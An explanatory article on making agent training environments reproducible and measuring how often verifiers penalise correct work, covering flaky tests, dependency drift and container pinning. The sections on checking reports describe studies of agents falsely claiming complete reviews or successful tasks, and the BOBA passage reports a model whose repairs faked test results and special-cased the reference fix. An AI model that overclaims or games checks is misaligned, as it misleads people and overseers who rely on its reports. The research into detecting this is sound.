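# Making agent training environments reproducible and measuring how often their checks penalise correct work

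## What a false penalty is and where it comes from

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and a training algorithm makes its behaviour more or less likely depending on a numerical *reward*. When the model is an AI agent, meaning a language model that runs commands, edits files and calls outside services, one complete attempt is called a *rollout*. A program called a *verifier* inspects the outcome and sets the reward. Verifiers make mistakes, including *false penalties*, which are penalties or withheld rewards for correct work or for a truthful report about it. Engineers reduce false penalties by making training environments reproducible, so that the same work gets the same verdict on any day and any machine. They estimate how many remain by running the verifier on work they already know is correct.

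Suppose an agent fixes a bug in a web library, runs the project's 200 tests and correctly reports that they all pass. The verifier then runs the same tests on a busier machine, where one test times out because a local server responds late. Since this result doesn't match the agent's report, the verifier scores the report as false. Training then discourages what the agent did, even though it fixed the bug and described the result accurately.

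In coding tasks the verifier is usually a test suite. In tasks that change a database it can be a deterministic state check. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the database the agent leaves behind with a stored target state and computes the reward from the difference. A *claim check* is a verifier that compares a statement in the agent's report, such as "all tests pass", with the state of the environment. Some versions also use the log of the agent's commands.

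### Why teams check reports

A team has reason to reward accurate reports as well as good work, because people act on the reports, as do other agents that pick up the job later, and the measurements from 2026 suggest that many reports are wrong.

The most direct evidence comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), which tested twelve models on five file-review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and a sprint plan drawn from a software team's backlog. A file counted as reviewed if at least one line unique to it appeared in the output of the agent's tools. Even by this generous standard, agents missed at least one required file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, usually by claiming a complete review and otherwise by not mentioning the skipped files.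 Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for runs that covered every file.

These rates are for demanding reviews and come from only five scenarios, which the team designed to provoke the behaviour because simpler sets of files did not reliably do so. Ordinary sessions look better, but false claims are still common. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' closing messages in simulated customer service with the database. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of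 failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports that, on short coding jobs, most of the fourteen agent configurations never reported a job as done after taking a shortcut. Difficulty alone cannot explain the differences between these results, since Advani found more false claims of success on easier tasks.

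Training may be part of the cause. Smyth and colleagues point out that OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

Having another language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded is easy but works badly. None of the judges that Advani tried on the customer-service tasks scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of successes from failures, because they treated confident closing language as evidence of success. A claim check therefore has to look at the environment or the records, but then any fault in the environment can cause the check to judge an honest agent dishonest.

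### Four outcomes and two rates

A report is truthful or untrue, and the check accepts or penalises it.

| | Check accepts | Check penalises |
|---|---|---|
| **Truthful report** | Correct acceptance | False penalty |
| **Untrue report** | False acceptance | Correct penalty |

The same table serves for work, with "correct" and "wrong" in place of "truthful" and "untrue". Two fractions come out of it, and people often mix them up:

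- False-penalty rate = false penalties ÷ all truthful reports (or all correct attempts)
- False share of penalties = false penalties ÷ all penalties

The false-penalty rate is how often a check penalises correct work, and therefore how often it penalises an agent that always reports truthfully. An engineer reviewing penalised rollouts sees the false share, which is the proportion of penalties that fall on correct work. Yang and colleagues' measurements give both figures for a detector, built on GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. The detector flagged about 2.2% of the faithful claims, but about 9% of its flags fell on faithful claims. The false share was higher because faithful claims outnumbered unfaithful ones by nearly four to one. It would rise further if agents became more honest and the detector stayed the same.

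The vocabulary in the literature is a trap. Papers on reward treat "correct" as the positive class, so a false penalty is a *false negative*; *The Verification Horizon* (2026) defines the term as a correct solution that fails the tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, write the false-negative rate as

ρ⁻ = P(r̃ = 0 | r* = 1),

where r* is the reward that the designer intends and r̃ the reward that the verifier gives. This is the false-penalty rate. (Random errors of this kind mostly slow learning, by their reading of the evidence.) Someone who thinks of the check as a lie detector counts the other way round. Advani's detectors look for false success, so the untrue claim is the positive class and an alarm on an honest agent is a *false positive*. A bare "false-positive rate of 2%" can thus describe a check that rarely punishes honest agents or one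 that rarely lets a false report through.

### What a mismatch can mean

When the report and the verifier disagree, three questions are in play:

- Was the report true of what the agent saw?
- Is it true of the environment's state now?
- Does the check measure the right thing?

In the slow server example, the report was true when the agent wrote it and the code still works, but the check measured how busy a machine was.

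An agent's report should be judged against the agent's own records of what it saw. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, counts a report as unsupported only if the records contradict it. Failing a held-out test does not by itself count against a report about the agent's own testing. One report that did count as unsupported came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which vouched for a final program file that differed from every version it had run.

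The rule makes a large practical difference. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark of successive feature requests, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing, and only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests. If the agent had written "my tests pass" after each stage where they did, every statement would have been true, but a claim check that relied on the hidden tests would have scored nearly half of them as lies. In those cases it is right to withhold the reward for the work, because the feature does not meet the specification, but penalising the true statement is a false penalty.

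A real observation can also come from the wrong state of the environment. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported production as "deployed and healthy". The healthy result came from an older commit, and the new build had not yet started. The report was untrue, but a crude check that searched the log for a healthy result would have accepted it. Their remedy is to require that evidence match the claim's target, conditions and state. Applying the same requirement to the verifier protects honest agents. If a package or shared service changed between the agent's run and the verifier's, the later result describes a different state and does not contradict the earlier one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes a reward's faithfulness to what the agent executed from its grounding in current evidence. A reward can meet one criterion and fail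 the other, as when an accurately logged search of an old cache returns an outdated fact.

Some checks require the wrong evidence. In one of the reports that Yang and colleagues annotated, the agent wrote that `npm install`, the command that installs JavaScript packages, had generated a lock file. The log showed no such file beforehand and a successful installation afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim as a normal effect of the command, but the detector flagged it because the agent had never checked that the file existed. If that flag were used as a reward, the agent would learn to run a pointless extra command or to leave the claim out. Because a score that only punishes false claims would favour the agent that says least, Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the task and the report separately, and testing the report score on an overstated, a faithful and an over-hedged account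 of the same work.

### The sources of false penalties

Careful review before release does not keep a verifier sound. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, went through human review, model-assisted auditing and attempts to exploit its tests. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 of the tasks needed repairs within months. In 16 of the 28 the instructions and the tests disagreed, in 12 something outside the task had changed since release, and in 8 the environment or its resource limits were at fault (some tasks had several defects). One task asks for a single file that works as both C and Python. After the maintainers repaired only its tests, the average pass rate across agents rose from 5% to 80%. Some repairs lowered pass rates, as in a typesetting task where a broken build had let wrong answers pass.

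Ordinary software projects have long struggled with *flaky tests*, which can both pass and fail on the same code. In *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021), 59% of the flakiness came from the order in which tests ran and 28% from infrastructure. Network use and randomness caused most of the rest. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2022) found a different mix among flaky tests that developers had dealt with in their commits. The most common causes were concurrency (20.7%), failures to wait for a delayed result (19.6%) and network trouble (12.6%), while dates and times accounted for 3.4%.

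Agent training adds its own causes of false penalties, many of them due to scale. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions that a team running many tasks at once can easily hit package registries' rate limits. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists repository builds that stop half-way, which a pipeline should record as setup failures and never as zero reward. Stable tests can also penalise correct work if they demand one particular solution. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged in SWE-Gym, an open training collection, had tests that reject correct fixes.

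| Source | Example | Does running again reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changed dependencies | In one Django task, *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* notes, tests fail on database teardown even with the reference fix | No, if the changed version stays in place |
| Unseeded randomness | A test draws random data without a fixed seed and fails on some draws | Yes, with enough runs |
| Test order and concurrency | One test alters a shared value that another test needs | Only if the order or timing varies between runs |
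| Clock and dates | A test treats a fixed date as lying in the future, and the date passes | No; a fault tied to the time of day shows up if the runs are spread out |
| Network services | A registry's rate limit blocks a download during grading | Yes for a brief outage, no for a blocked network |
| Resource limits | Buchanan and colleagues found reference solutions that ran into a task's memory or disk limit | Only in borderline cases |
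| Sandbox crashes | The container dies before the agent finishes; faults of this general kind affected about 27% of the trials behind one analysis by Buchanan and colleagues | Usually |
| Tests that demand one solution | Zhang and colleagues cite a test that relies on a private method which the bug report never names | No |

The standard first defence against tests with inconsistent results is to run them again. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), for instance, runs each test suite three times and excludes any test whose result changes. This catches tests that fail often, but a test that fails independently in one run out of twenty will pass all three runs about 86% of the time (0.95³) and stay in the suite.

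More runs would narrow that gap, but they would not correct a verifier that is wrong in the same way each time. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) took 1,929 archived evaluations of a self-modifying coding agent and ran each one six more times, three with four processors and three with a quarter of a processor. Only two evaluations gave varying results. Another 23 contradicted the archived verdict in all six runs. Nine of these involved tests for Sphinx, a documentation tool, that fetch an outside web address, which the reruns could not reach because they were cut off from the network. Seven followed a revision of the list of required tests. The remaining seven, all on one Django task, did not recur on a second host, so repeating them only on the first would have made those verdicts look reliable. The team never isolated the cause.

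A *reference-fix run*, in which the verifier must pass a known correct solution, catches some of these constant errors, including a blocked network or too little memory. But a verifier can pass the reference fix and still reject other correct fixes. Ding and colleagues tested an offline store of Go packages that they had assembled from the reference fix's dependencies. The reference fix passed on all 11 tasks they tried. The verifier rejected 6 of 15 other fixes that the benchmark had already accepted, and it did so every time, because those 6 needed packages or versions missing from the store. All 6 passed once the researchers supplied what was missing. The team had picked these tasks because problems were likely there, so the 6 in 15 rate can't be used to estimate how common the fault is elsewhere.

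Running the reference fix also fails to catch tests that accept only one solution, for much the same reason. The developer who wrote the reference fix usually wrote the tests alongside it, so the fix already contains any private name or exact wording that the tests require. Zhang and colleagues exposed such tests by having AI models write a different fix that followed the bug report, then running the tests on it. Someone still has to decide whether the alternative fix is a fair reading of the report. Two of the researchers independently reviewed 45 of the suspect test conditions without seeing the audit's verdicts. In 33 cases, both concluded that neither the bug report nor the code determined what the test required.

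## SWE-rebench V2: building a fixed container for every task

A team can remove many of these faults when it builds the environments. The usual method is to give each task its own *container*, an isolated process with its own files and network settings. A container starts from an *image*, a stored, read-only copy of all the files the process needs, including system libraries and the project's code. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that produced 32,079 such tasks in 20 programming languages without a person checking each one.

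### From merged change to task

SWE-rebench V2 builds its tasks from public data on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. Developers there usually submit a fix as a *pull request*, a proposed change that other developers review and merge. The pipeline takes merged pull requests that change both the program and its tests. The edits to test files supply the verifier, and the remaining edits are the reference fix. The linked bug report or feature request, which GitHub calls an *issue*, becomes the agent's instructions.

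| Stage | Pull requests left | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|
| All collected | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| With tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| With tests and a linked issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| From sufficiently popular and active repositories | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Environment runs, and the reference fix makes a failing test pass | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Clear issue text | 32,079 | 3,617 |

The early filters remove most changes because developers usually submit them without tests or without a linked issue. The popularity filter saves money by reducing the number of repositories whose installation has to be worked out. In the common languages, it keeps about a fifth of the repositories but about 80% of the candidate tasks. The largest proportional loss comes at the stage where the pipeline has to run code, which only 7% of the 583,809 candidates passed. A panel of language models then removed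 tasks with unclear instructions, and the AI company Prime Intellect later filtered the released set again.

### Working out the installation

Each language gets a base image with its compiler or interpreter and some common system libraries. A language model writes the image's *Dockerfile*, the list of commands that the container tool Docker uses to build it. Large languages get several base images. Java has one each for versions 11, 17 and 21 of its development kit, so that old projects have the tools they need.

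An agent then works out how to install the project by reading the documentation and build files, trying an installation, and using the errors to try again until the test suite runs. It does this once per repository, on the most recent task, and the pipeline reuses the result for the repository's other tasks. The agent outputs the install commands that were necessary and worked, plus a command that runs the full test suite. It is instructed to install from a *lock file* if the project has one, which records the exact version of every package, including those that other packages need. It is also instructed to turn off cached test results, since these could come from before an edit to the code.

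The pipeline then reruns the installation and tests from the recorded commands. The agent may have left something on disk during earlier attempts that its final list of commands doesn't account for, and a rerun can reveal this.

The verifier also needs the result of each test by name. In Scala and related languages, the order and names in the printed output can change between runs, so the pipeline uses structured XML reports where the test tool can write them. For other tools, a language model writes a parser from sample logs and revises it up to five times. A parser that missed the line for a passing test would make a good fix look incomplete. In compiled languages such as C and C++, tests run a built program rather than the source code, so the agent adds a command that recompiles the project after a patch. Without it, the tests would run the old program and reject every correct fix.

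Finally, the pipeline adds the updated tests and runs the whole suite on the unfixed code, then applies the reference fix and runs the suite again. It keeps the task if at least one test goes from failing to passing. Running the whole suite shows whether a fix breaks something elsewhere, but it also means that any flaky test in the project can make a verdict wrong, and one run in each state will reveal few of them. *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark whose containers also come from an agent's successful commands, runs the relevant tests five times and discards tasks with unstable results.

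Reusing one installation for a whole repository saves a lot of work, but some fixes change the project's own dependencies. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory systems, points out that a valid fix of this kind can fail if it is tested in an environment prepared for the unfixed code. Its pipeline prepares an environment for each state of the code, freezes it, and restores it in a fresh offline container for each of three test runs. In SWE-rebench V2, a reference fix with this problem would fail validation, and the pipeline would drop the task. An agent's valid fix can still fail if it needs a package that the reference fix didn't, as with the Go packages described earlier.

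### The setup experiment

To test how well an agent can do this job, Badertdinov and colleagues took 103 existing benchmark tasks for which people had already written setup instructions. Each task came from a different repository, and the set covered ten languages, with 55 tasks in Python. They ran each automated method ten times independently on each task, and counted a run as successful only if exactly the same tests went from failing to passing as under the manual setup.

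| Method | One attempt | Within three | Within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of model calls, no interaction | 12.1% | 14.2% | 15.7% |
| Agent using Qwen3-Coder-30B | 17.4% | 30.5% | 46.1% |
| Agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 37.3% | 59.8% |
| Agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B, longest context | 27.1% | 44.4% | 62.7% |

In the method without interaction, a model follows a fixed sequence in which it reads a set list of files, writes install commands and revises them from the error logs. Extra attempts barely help, which suggests that it fails on the same repositories each time. The agents improve a lot with extra attempts, and even the small-model agent beats the fixed sequence with the large model. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) had tried both approaches for *SWE-rebench*, the Python-only predecessor, and kept the fixed sequence because it was cheaper.

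The 62.7% figure counts a repository as solved if any of ten attempts matched the manual setup, but a team mining new repositories has no manual setup to show which attempt was right. The production pipeline made one attempt per repository and succeeded on about 20%. Its standard was also looser, because it had no reference list of tests to match. If an image lacks a database driver, for example, 40 tests might fail both before and after the reference fix. The verifier can't require those tests to pass, so the task stays in the dataset with a weaker check. An agent that runs the suite and reports 40 failures is then correctly describing a broken environment, and a check on the agent's claims has to allow for that.

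Success rates elsewhere vary widely, and mostly reflect which projects a team attempted and how it defined success. In *SWE-Compass* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), automated builds worked about 2% of the time, and repairs by 30 expert annotators raised that to about 8%. *DOCKSMITH* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a model specifically to build containers. The model succeeded on 39.7% of a benchmark's tasks overall, with rates of 63% in Go, 19% in Java and 16% in C++.

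Newer models do better, but some of their repairs fake the expected test results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark of long chains of changes to a repository, began with 397 environments, 225 of which passed their reference-fix runs without repair. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 167 of the other 172. An audit of the repaired images then found tricks such as code that rewrote a passing result as a failure so that the task appeared to need fixing. Some images treated the reference fix as a special case, which a reference-fix run can't detect, so someone has to read a model's repairs as well as run them.

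### What a stored image leaves open

Docker identifies an image by its *digest*, a checksum of its content. A team that starts its containers by digest gets the same files every time, which is a large part of what a hermetic environment requires. But a container shares its host's operating-system kernel and clock, and it can usually reach the internet unless someone turns the network off. SWE-rebench V2 stores each project's packages in the image so that test runs need no network installs and can't fail because of the package registry, although a test that contacts a website still depends on that website.

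Ding and colleagues ran into this problem on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks. In October 2026, all the image digests they had recorded were unchanged, yet on five tasks the reference fix fails when the evaluator blocks the network. Leaving the network on doesn't always help. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* lists a Sphinx task that fails because an external site now rejects its request.

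*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a stricter pipeline, which turns developers' sessions with coding agents into tasks and runs the tests with networking fully disabled. The environment builder does have network access while it writes the build file. The test runner has to start offline on both the original and the finished code, so the builder must also install packages that only the finished code needs. The builder gets a list of tools that the developer's machine evidently had, reconstructed from the sessions, because the project's own files don't mention much of that software.

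### Pinning a build file

A stored image doesn't change, but rebuilding from its Dockerfile later can produce a different one. Badertdinov and colleagues' sample base Dockerfile, for the language Julia, starts from `julia:1.10-bookworm` and installs a dozen system packages without version numbers. The part after the colon is a *tag*, a label that the publisher can move to a newer image. The 32,079 tasks that come with ready-made images are unaffected, but the team released over 120,000 more tasks as installation and test recipes, and anyone who builds from those later may get different software.

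A small web project might have this build file:

```
FROM python:3.11-slim
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y git
RUN pip install flask requests
COPY . /app
```

Every line except the last can bring in something new on a later build. Pinned, the file looks like this:

```
FROM python:3.11-slim@sha256:<digest>
COPY packages/ /packages/
RUN dpkg -i /packages/system/*.deb
RUN pip install --no-index --find-links=/packages/python \
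    --require-hashes -r /packages/requirements.lock
COPY . /app
```

The digest identifies one exact base image. The system packages (git and its dependencies) and the Python packages come from stored files, and the lock file records the Python packages' versions and checksums. Adding a version number to the original `apt-get` line would be a weaker fix, because it works only while the package archive still serves that version.

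Pinning only the packages that a project names directly is not enough either. Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, gives an example file that pins Flask, a web framework, to version 3.0.0 and produces two identical images in a row. But Flask needs several other packages, and pinning Flask does not fix their versions. Two builds on the same afternoon will probably install the same versions, but a build a year later may not.

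### How often old builds fail or differ

Solarin sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories with Dockerfiles and could build an image from 56.1% of them. Building each of those twice in succession gave bit-for-bit identical images for only 2.7%. Standardising the timestamps made another 18.6% identical, but 78.7% still differed. Training doesn't require images to match this closely, since many of the differences were in logs, caches and file dates, which seldom change test results.

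A comparison of package versions is closer to what a training team needs. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) took 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub in 2023 and repeated them less than two years later; 3,836 (72%) still built. They could compare old and new packages for 1,096 images, and only 70 of those had the same packages at the same versions. In half of the images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version.

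Keeping the image avoids these problems, but only while the image remains accessible. Malka and colleagues found where 3,620 images were originally stored, but 2,079 of those images were no longer accessible. A team that depends on a public registry therefore needs to keep its own copies.

Good habits in writing Dockerfiles, including pinning, explained very little of the variation in whether a file still built (an R² of 0.05), although the files for Docker's own official images did better than the rest, with 88% still building. Pinning may have helped little because a typical file pins one kind of package and leaves the others unpinned, but the data can't confirm this. Nix, a package manager in which one revision of the package collection fixes the build instructions for everything in it, has a far better record. In *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time*, Malka, Zacchiroli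 and Zimmermann (2024) used it to rebuild 99.94% of about 14,000 packages from a six-year-old revision. Nix can also produce Docker images, but someone first has to write a Nix description of each project.

Many old projects leave no record of which library versions to pin. Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar (2026) found in *Yesterday's Code, Today's Dependencies* that 82.9% of the PHP releases they collected had no lock file. They installed 3,660 such releases twice, once with any library version the project's own rules allow today and once with only those published by the project's release date. 47.8% of the releases passed their tests with today's libraries, and 54.9% passed with the older ones.

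All 349 releases that passed only with the older libraries also installed successfully with the modern ones, so a successful installation is poor evidence that an environment is right. Another 88 passed only with modern libraries. Of these, 51 involved an old plugin that needed an earlier version of the package manager, which suggests that tool versions should be chosen by date, as well as package versions.

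Mahmud and colleagues also checked the method against the versions recorded in lock files for a separate set of releases. The date cutoff recovered 80.7% of the recorded versions on average, compared with 13.5% for the modern selection. Some pipelines that build coding tasks already use a date cutoff. The installer described in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) can install only package versions released by the date of the code, and the one in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) excludes versions released after the issue.

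Recording package versions is easier while the environment still works. In the 2025 pipeline, Badertdinov and colleagues recorded the exact version of every installed package after each successful setup. Versions can also be pinned later to repair a broken task. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* mentions a task from tokio, a library for the Rust language, that failed until the team pinned three packages. Removing an outside dependency is better still, because it leaves nothing to pin. When Buchanan and colleagues repaired the Terminal-Bench tasks that had drifted, they removed the outside dependency where possible and otherwise pinned it.

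### AutoBuilder and LinkedIn's pipeline

The Chinese company Kuaishou made environments for its KAT-Coder model with AutoBuilder, a system that resembles SWE-rebench V2 in outline but has a more explicit standard for accepting an environment. According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a build agent writes a script that installs the project and runs its tests from a clean copy of the code. A verification agent runs the script in an isolated sandbox and returns details of any failure so the build agent can try again. The verification agent ignores the exit code, the number a command returns to indicate success or failure, because a command can return a success code without having run the intended tests. AutoBuilder accepts the environment only if the test framework collects more than 90% of the expected tests and they give the same results across runs.

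This rule would catch many cases like the missing database driver. If the missing dependency stops enough test files from loading, the count falls below 90% and the build agent has to try again. But if the tests load and then fail in the same way every time, both conditions hold and the rule misses the fault.

AutoBuilder's build success rate rose from 16.5% to 57.2% once it had a prepared base environment, templates for each language and build system, and a searchable library of configurations that had worked before. It produced over 100,000 environments in 12 languages. AutoBuilder also applies in advance any dependency updates in the reference fix, unless they are part of the intended challenge. This deals with much of the problem that *MemDev-Bench* describes.

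In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025) at LinkedIn started with about 1,000 real build failures from the company's own repositories. They counted a repair as successful if the project built and passed validation afterwards. However, 40% of past fixes no longer built. If those fixes were right when developers made them, a verifier running in the current environment would have rejected 40% of known good work. Another problem was that 1% of the old failures now succeeded with no fix at all, so an agent could have earned the reward by doing nothing. The team removed those problems.

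Much of the instability came from version rules with wildcards, which allow the newest release, and from a service that upgraded dependencies automatically. Pinning the dependencies and switching off the upgrades recovered about 20% of the failed fixes. If that means a fifth of the 40% that had failed, roughly a third of all past fixes still didn't build. For its first stage of training, on recorded successful attempts, the team used only problems it could reproduce. Pinning dependencies later can't restore versions that nobody recorded, which is a good reason to freeze an environment as soon as it works.

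### Does frozen software train agents for the past?

A drawback of freezing packages is that agents practise with libraries whose interfaces may since have changed. The tasks in SWE-rebench V2 date from 2014 to 2025. At LinkedIn, 81% of the errors in the data had to do with dependencies, so most of the work was coping with changing packages. Zhu and colleagues also found that training carried over poorly between environments. Reinforcement learning in a simplified copy of their pipeline raised success on test problems there from 17% to 24% but brought only marginal gains in the full pipeline. This supports the concern about old packages only indirectly, because the two pipelines differed in procedure and not in the age of their packages.

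However, the objection conflates the age of the software with its stability during grading. A team can freeze this month's packages as easily as those from 2019, and it can add new tasks as projects change. It must prevent packages from changing between the agent's run and the verifier's.

Some tasks also require agents to deal with a changed environment. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026) gives agents old code with newer packages and asks them to make the code work again. A filter in front of Python's package index hides everything released after a chosen date, so both the old and new environments are fixed. *BeyondSWE* also has dependency-migration tasks. KAT-Coder's developers put missing or mismatched packages, temporary command failures and noisy logs into the training environments so that the model would learn to keep diagnosing after an error. These faults needn't cause false penalties as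 long as they stay out of the verifier's own run.

The other option is to update old tasks to current packages, but this can change the task. Mahmud and colleagues moved 1,191 PHP projects from version 7.4 of the language to version 8.3 and looked for projects whose tests broke, since these could serve as migration tasks. They found 430 with libraries from the release date and 253 with modern libraries, and all but one of the 253 were also among the 430. The modern libraries had already fixed many of the failures that an agent would otherwise have had to repair. Mahmud and colleagues consider both kinds of benchmark valid and ask benchmark makers to say which kind they have built. A team that updates a task's packages also has to repeat the reference-fix run, because the earlier result applies only to the old packages.

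## Qiskit's tests run 10,000 times: seeds, reruns and quarantine

Freezing an environment stops its software from changing, but some tests, called flaky tests, give different results on the same software. Freezing also preserves these tests, because developers' later fixes never reach the stored image. Running the same suite many times can reveal them. In *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2026) took 23 releases of Terra, the core library of the quantum-programming toolkit Qiskit, and ran each release's test suite 10,000 times, using about 70 CPU-years. The tests run on ordinary computers, so quantum hardware did not affect the results.

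### What 10,000 runs revealed

Each run started in a clean container with fixed versions of Python and the Rust compiler, though one tool still looked up some dependencies over the network. The team scheduled 11,000 runs per release, to allow for network failures, and kept the first 10,000 that worked. The team always ran the tests in the same order and added no artificial delays or load, so it will have missed tests that fail only under other conditions.

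After seeing early results, Qiskit's developers pointed out that the researchers were running more tests in parallel than the project normally does. Flakiness fell once the researchers corrected this. A training team should therefore check a suite at the level of parallelism it will use for grading, since a check with less parallelism would understate the flakiness.

Only 62 of 27,026 distinct tests were flaky, meaning they both passed and failed on the same release. No release had more than 27 flaky tests (0.17% of its tests). The median failure rate of the 62 was 0.09%, or about one run in 1,100, and 34 failed in at most one run in 1,000. But 13 failed in more than 10% of runs, including three that failed in at least 99%.

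Tests that fail often are easy to notice, but they can still enter a verifier by chance. SWE-rebench V2 runs the tests once before the reference fix and once after, so an unrelated test that fails with probability f will appear to go from failing to passing with probability f(1 − f). A test that fails half the time has a one in four chance of entering the verifier this way, and it would then reject correct solutions about half the time.

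Two of the researchers separately examined the code, failure messages and history of each of the 62 flaky tests, then agreed on a likely cause. They attributed 30 to rounding in floating-point arithmetic. In one family of tests, matrix entries differed between runs by about 1.75 × 10⁻¹⁶, which was enough to make a very strict comparison fail. They attributed four tests to unseeded randomness and one to multithreading. The other 27 had rarer or unclear causes.

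*An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* had ruled out rounding as a cause because Python's own arithmetic is deterministic. A plausible explanation for the difference is that numerical software like Qiskit does much of its arithmetic in compiled libraries, which may add numbers in a different order from run to run.

Developers resolved eight of these flaky tests with small changes, by fixing a seed (3), changing the test environment (3) or deleting the test (2). The other 54 stopped being flaky only when developers removed the feature (29) or rewrote the component (25). A team that trains on a stored copy of the old code gets none of these changes, so it has to deal with the flaky tests itself.

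### Earlier counts in companies and Python projects

Older figures show that Qiskit's tests are not unusually flaky. In 2017 the Google Testing Blog reported that about 63,000 of the company's tests, under 2% of the total, had a flaky run in one week. Larger tests were much more likely to be flaky. *De-Flake Your Tests* (Ziftci and Cavalcanti, 2020) instead cites the share of test failures that came from flakiness, which was 4.56% at Google over 15 months and an estimated 5% for Microsoft's Windows and Dynamics products.

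This second measure, like the false share of penalties, depends on how often the code is really wrong, so a value measured at a company doesn't apply to a training run.

*An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* ran 876,186 tests from 22,352 projects 400 times each and found 0.86% of them flaky. Problems with test order dominate its results because half of those runs were in shuffled order. Only 952 tests, or 0.11%, were flaky in a fixed order for reasons specific to those tests. That is close to Qiskit's average of 0.08% per release, although Kim and colleagues ran each suite far more often.

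In ordinary development, flaky tests mainly waste people's time. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites an industrial estimate that they take up at least 2.5% of developers' productive time, and that the computing cost of reruns is negligible by comparison. A developer who sees an odd failure can rerun the test and ignore the first result, but a training algorithm uses whatever reward it gets.

### How many runs are enough

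Suppose a test fails with probability f in each run, independently of the other runs. It passes all n runs with probability (1 − f)ⁿ and fails all of them with probability fⁿ. In every other case the results disagree and expose it, so the chance of catching it is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ − fⁿ.

| Failure rate | Caught in 3 runs | In 10 runs | In 1,000 runs | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
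| 10% | 27% | 65% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 5% | 14% | 40% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

For small failure rates, the last column is roughly 3 divided by f. The median flaky test in Qiskit would need about 3,300 runs.

Flaky tests in real collections fail at different rates, so a few runs find the flakiest ones and later runs find fewer new ones. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier project that found 811 flaky tests in 10,000 runs. Ten runs would have found about 26% of them, 100 runs 45% and 1,000 runs 67%. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* estimates that 95% confidence requires 170 runs for a typical test whose flakiness doesn't depend on test order, and 31 shuffled runs for one whose flakiness does.

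For a training team, whether the whole suite passes matters more than any single test, and small failure rates add up across a suite. If m tests each fail independently with probability f, a correct solution fails at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. With 200 tests that each fail 0.1% of the time, this is 18%, even though ten reruns would have only a 1% chance of showing that any given one of those tests is flaky.

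The calculation for 200 flaky tests assumes that they fail independently. But in *Systemic Flakiness*, Parry, Hilton and colleagues (2025) found that 75% of 810 flaky tests belonged to clusters that tended to fail together, with an average of 13.5 tests in each. If the 200 tests formed 15 groups that always failed as one, the suite would reject only 1.5% of correct solutions. Most suites also have far fewer than 200 flaky tests. Qiskit's worst releases had 27, and 27 independent tests at the median rate would reject a correct solution about 2.4% of the time. A single test that fails in a tenth of runs would reject more correct solutions than those 27 combined.

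Repeating the reference-fix run is therefore a sensible way to measure the suite's failure rate directly. If the fix passes all n runs, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A bound of 1% takes 300 clean runs, and three clean runs exclude only failure rates above 63%. Few teams can run every task 300 times, but a handful of runs per task is enough to find and remove the worst suites. Pooling the results of thousands of tasks then gives a good estimate of the average failure rate among the suites that remain.

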